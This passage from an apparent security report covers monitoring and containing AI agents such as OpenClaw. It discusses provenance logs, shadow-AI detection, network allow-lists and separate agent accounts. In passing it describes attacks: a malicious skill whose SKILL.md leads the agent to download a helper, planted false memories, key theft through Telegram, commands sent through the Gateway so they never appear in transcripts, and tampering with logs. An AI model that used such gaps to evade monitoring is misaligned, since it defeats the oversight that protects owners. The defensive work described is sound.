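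Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer and recommends running it on a separate machine or virtual machine, with accounts and data that exist only for the agent. It also provides search queries that look for skills installed on few of a company's computers, unexpected shells or download tools, and newly opened network ports.

The separate machine is probably the most useful part of this advice for detection. A developer's laptop has so many legitimate uses that almost nothing on it is unusual. On a machine that only processes invoices, a new program or unfamiliar connection is much more informative, so the same rules should raise fewer false alarms.

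A company also has to know which computers run agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for agents that employees use without approval. The difficult cases include an agent that runs for only a few seconds and one that runs inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, where monitoring on the Windows side captures little of the activity.

### Logs that link actions to instructions

An ordinary log lists events in order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, explains that working out how those events depended on each other requires a graph connecting instructions, tool calls, memory changes and actions. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) uses a plugin to build such a graph for OpenClaw. Its audit rules can trace a suspicious action forward to check whether it affected the agent's memory or another agent.

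For the malicious invoice skill, such a graph could link the helper's download to a sentence in SKILL.md, whereas an ordinary process record would show only that the agent opened a shell. It could also link an action to a false memory stored weeks earlier, if the log covered both sessions.

A log can link a tool call to the model call that produced it without showing which input caused it. The same prompt may contain the owner's request, a skill and a stranger's email, and any of them could have led to the tool call. *Agent libOS* (2026) records a chain from each model call to its effects but does not claim to identify this kind of cause. It mentions another method, AttriGuard, which replays a step under altered conditions to infer whether the action came from the user's request or from untrusted material. Replaying every step would take a lot of computation, so a company might reserve it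 for risky actions such as payments.

Some attacks bypass the model. In the link attack, depthfirst's researcher sent a command through the Gateway, so the agent's transcript would not contain it, but the computer's process records could show it. A company with both logs could look for commands that have no matching tool call. Scheduled jobs would need separate treatment because they can run long after the conversation that created them. *Agent-Warden* (2026) may help because it tracks how activity passes between processes and files, though it deliberately does not try to interpret prompts.

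These logs are themselves a security risk because they can contain private documents and passwords. ADR found hundreds of credentials that Uber's employees had accidentally shared outside the company. An intruder with the agent's permissions may also be able to edit logs stored on the same computer. Promptly copying the logs to a separate system that only a few people can access reduces the risk of tampering without adding much risk of exposure.

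### Network limits and separate accounts

Microsoft and Cyera both recommend limiting outbound network access, which works without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. An agent that only handles invoices may need to reach its model, the mail provider and the owner's chat app. Blocking everything else would stop the malicious skill from downloading its helper. A blocked attempt would also be a valuable alert, because harmless attempts to connect elsewhere should be rare.

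The limits are less useful for an agent that does research on the open web, because nobody can list in advance the sites it will need. They also do not stop theft through a permitted service. The skills that sent private keys through Telegram could have used the same address as the owner's own bot, and a filter that checks only addresses would allow both.

If the agent signs in as the owner, an analyst may not be able to tell which of them deleted a file or read an email. Giving the agent its own account solves this, but it does not show whether the agent was following the owner or an attacker. Chen and colleagues' records correctly identified the agent in every matched run, but the harmful changes still looked like the harmless ones.

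The greater benefit of a separate account is that it can have fewer permissions. The invoice agent could have read-only access to a mailbox that receives nothing but invoices. A malicious skill could still steal the invoices, but it could not reset the owner's bank password through email or send messages in the owner's name.

A separate account for the agent also makes it less disruptive to act on a doubtful alert. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends having a way to suspend the agent's identity and stop its processes without interrupting the user's session. A security team could then pause the agent before investigating, and a false alarm would only delay the agent's work slightly.
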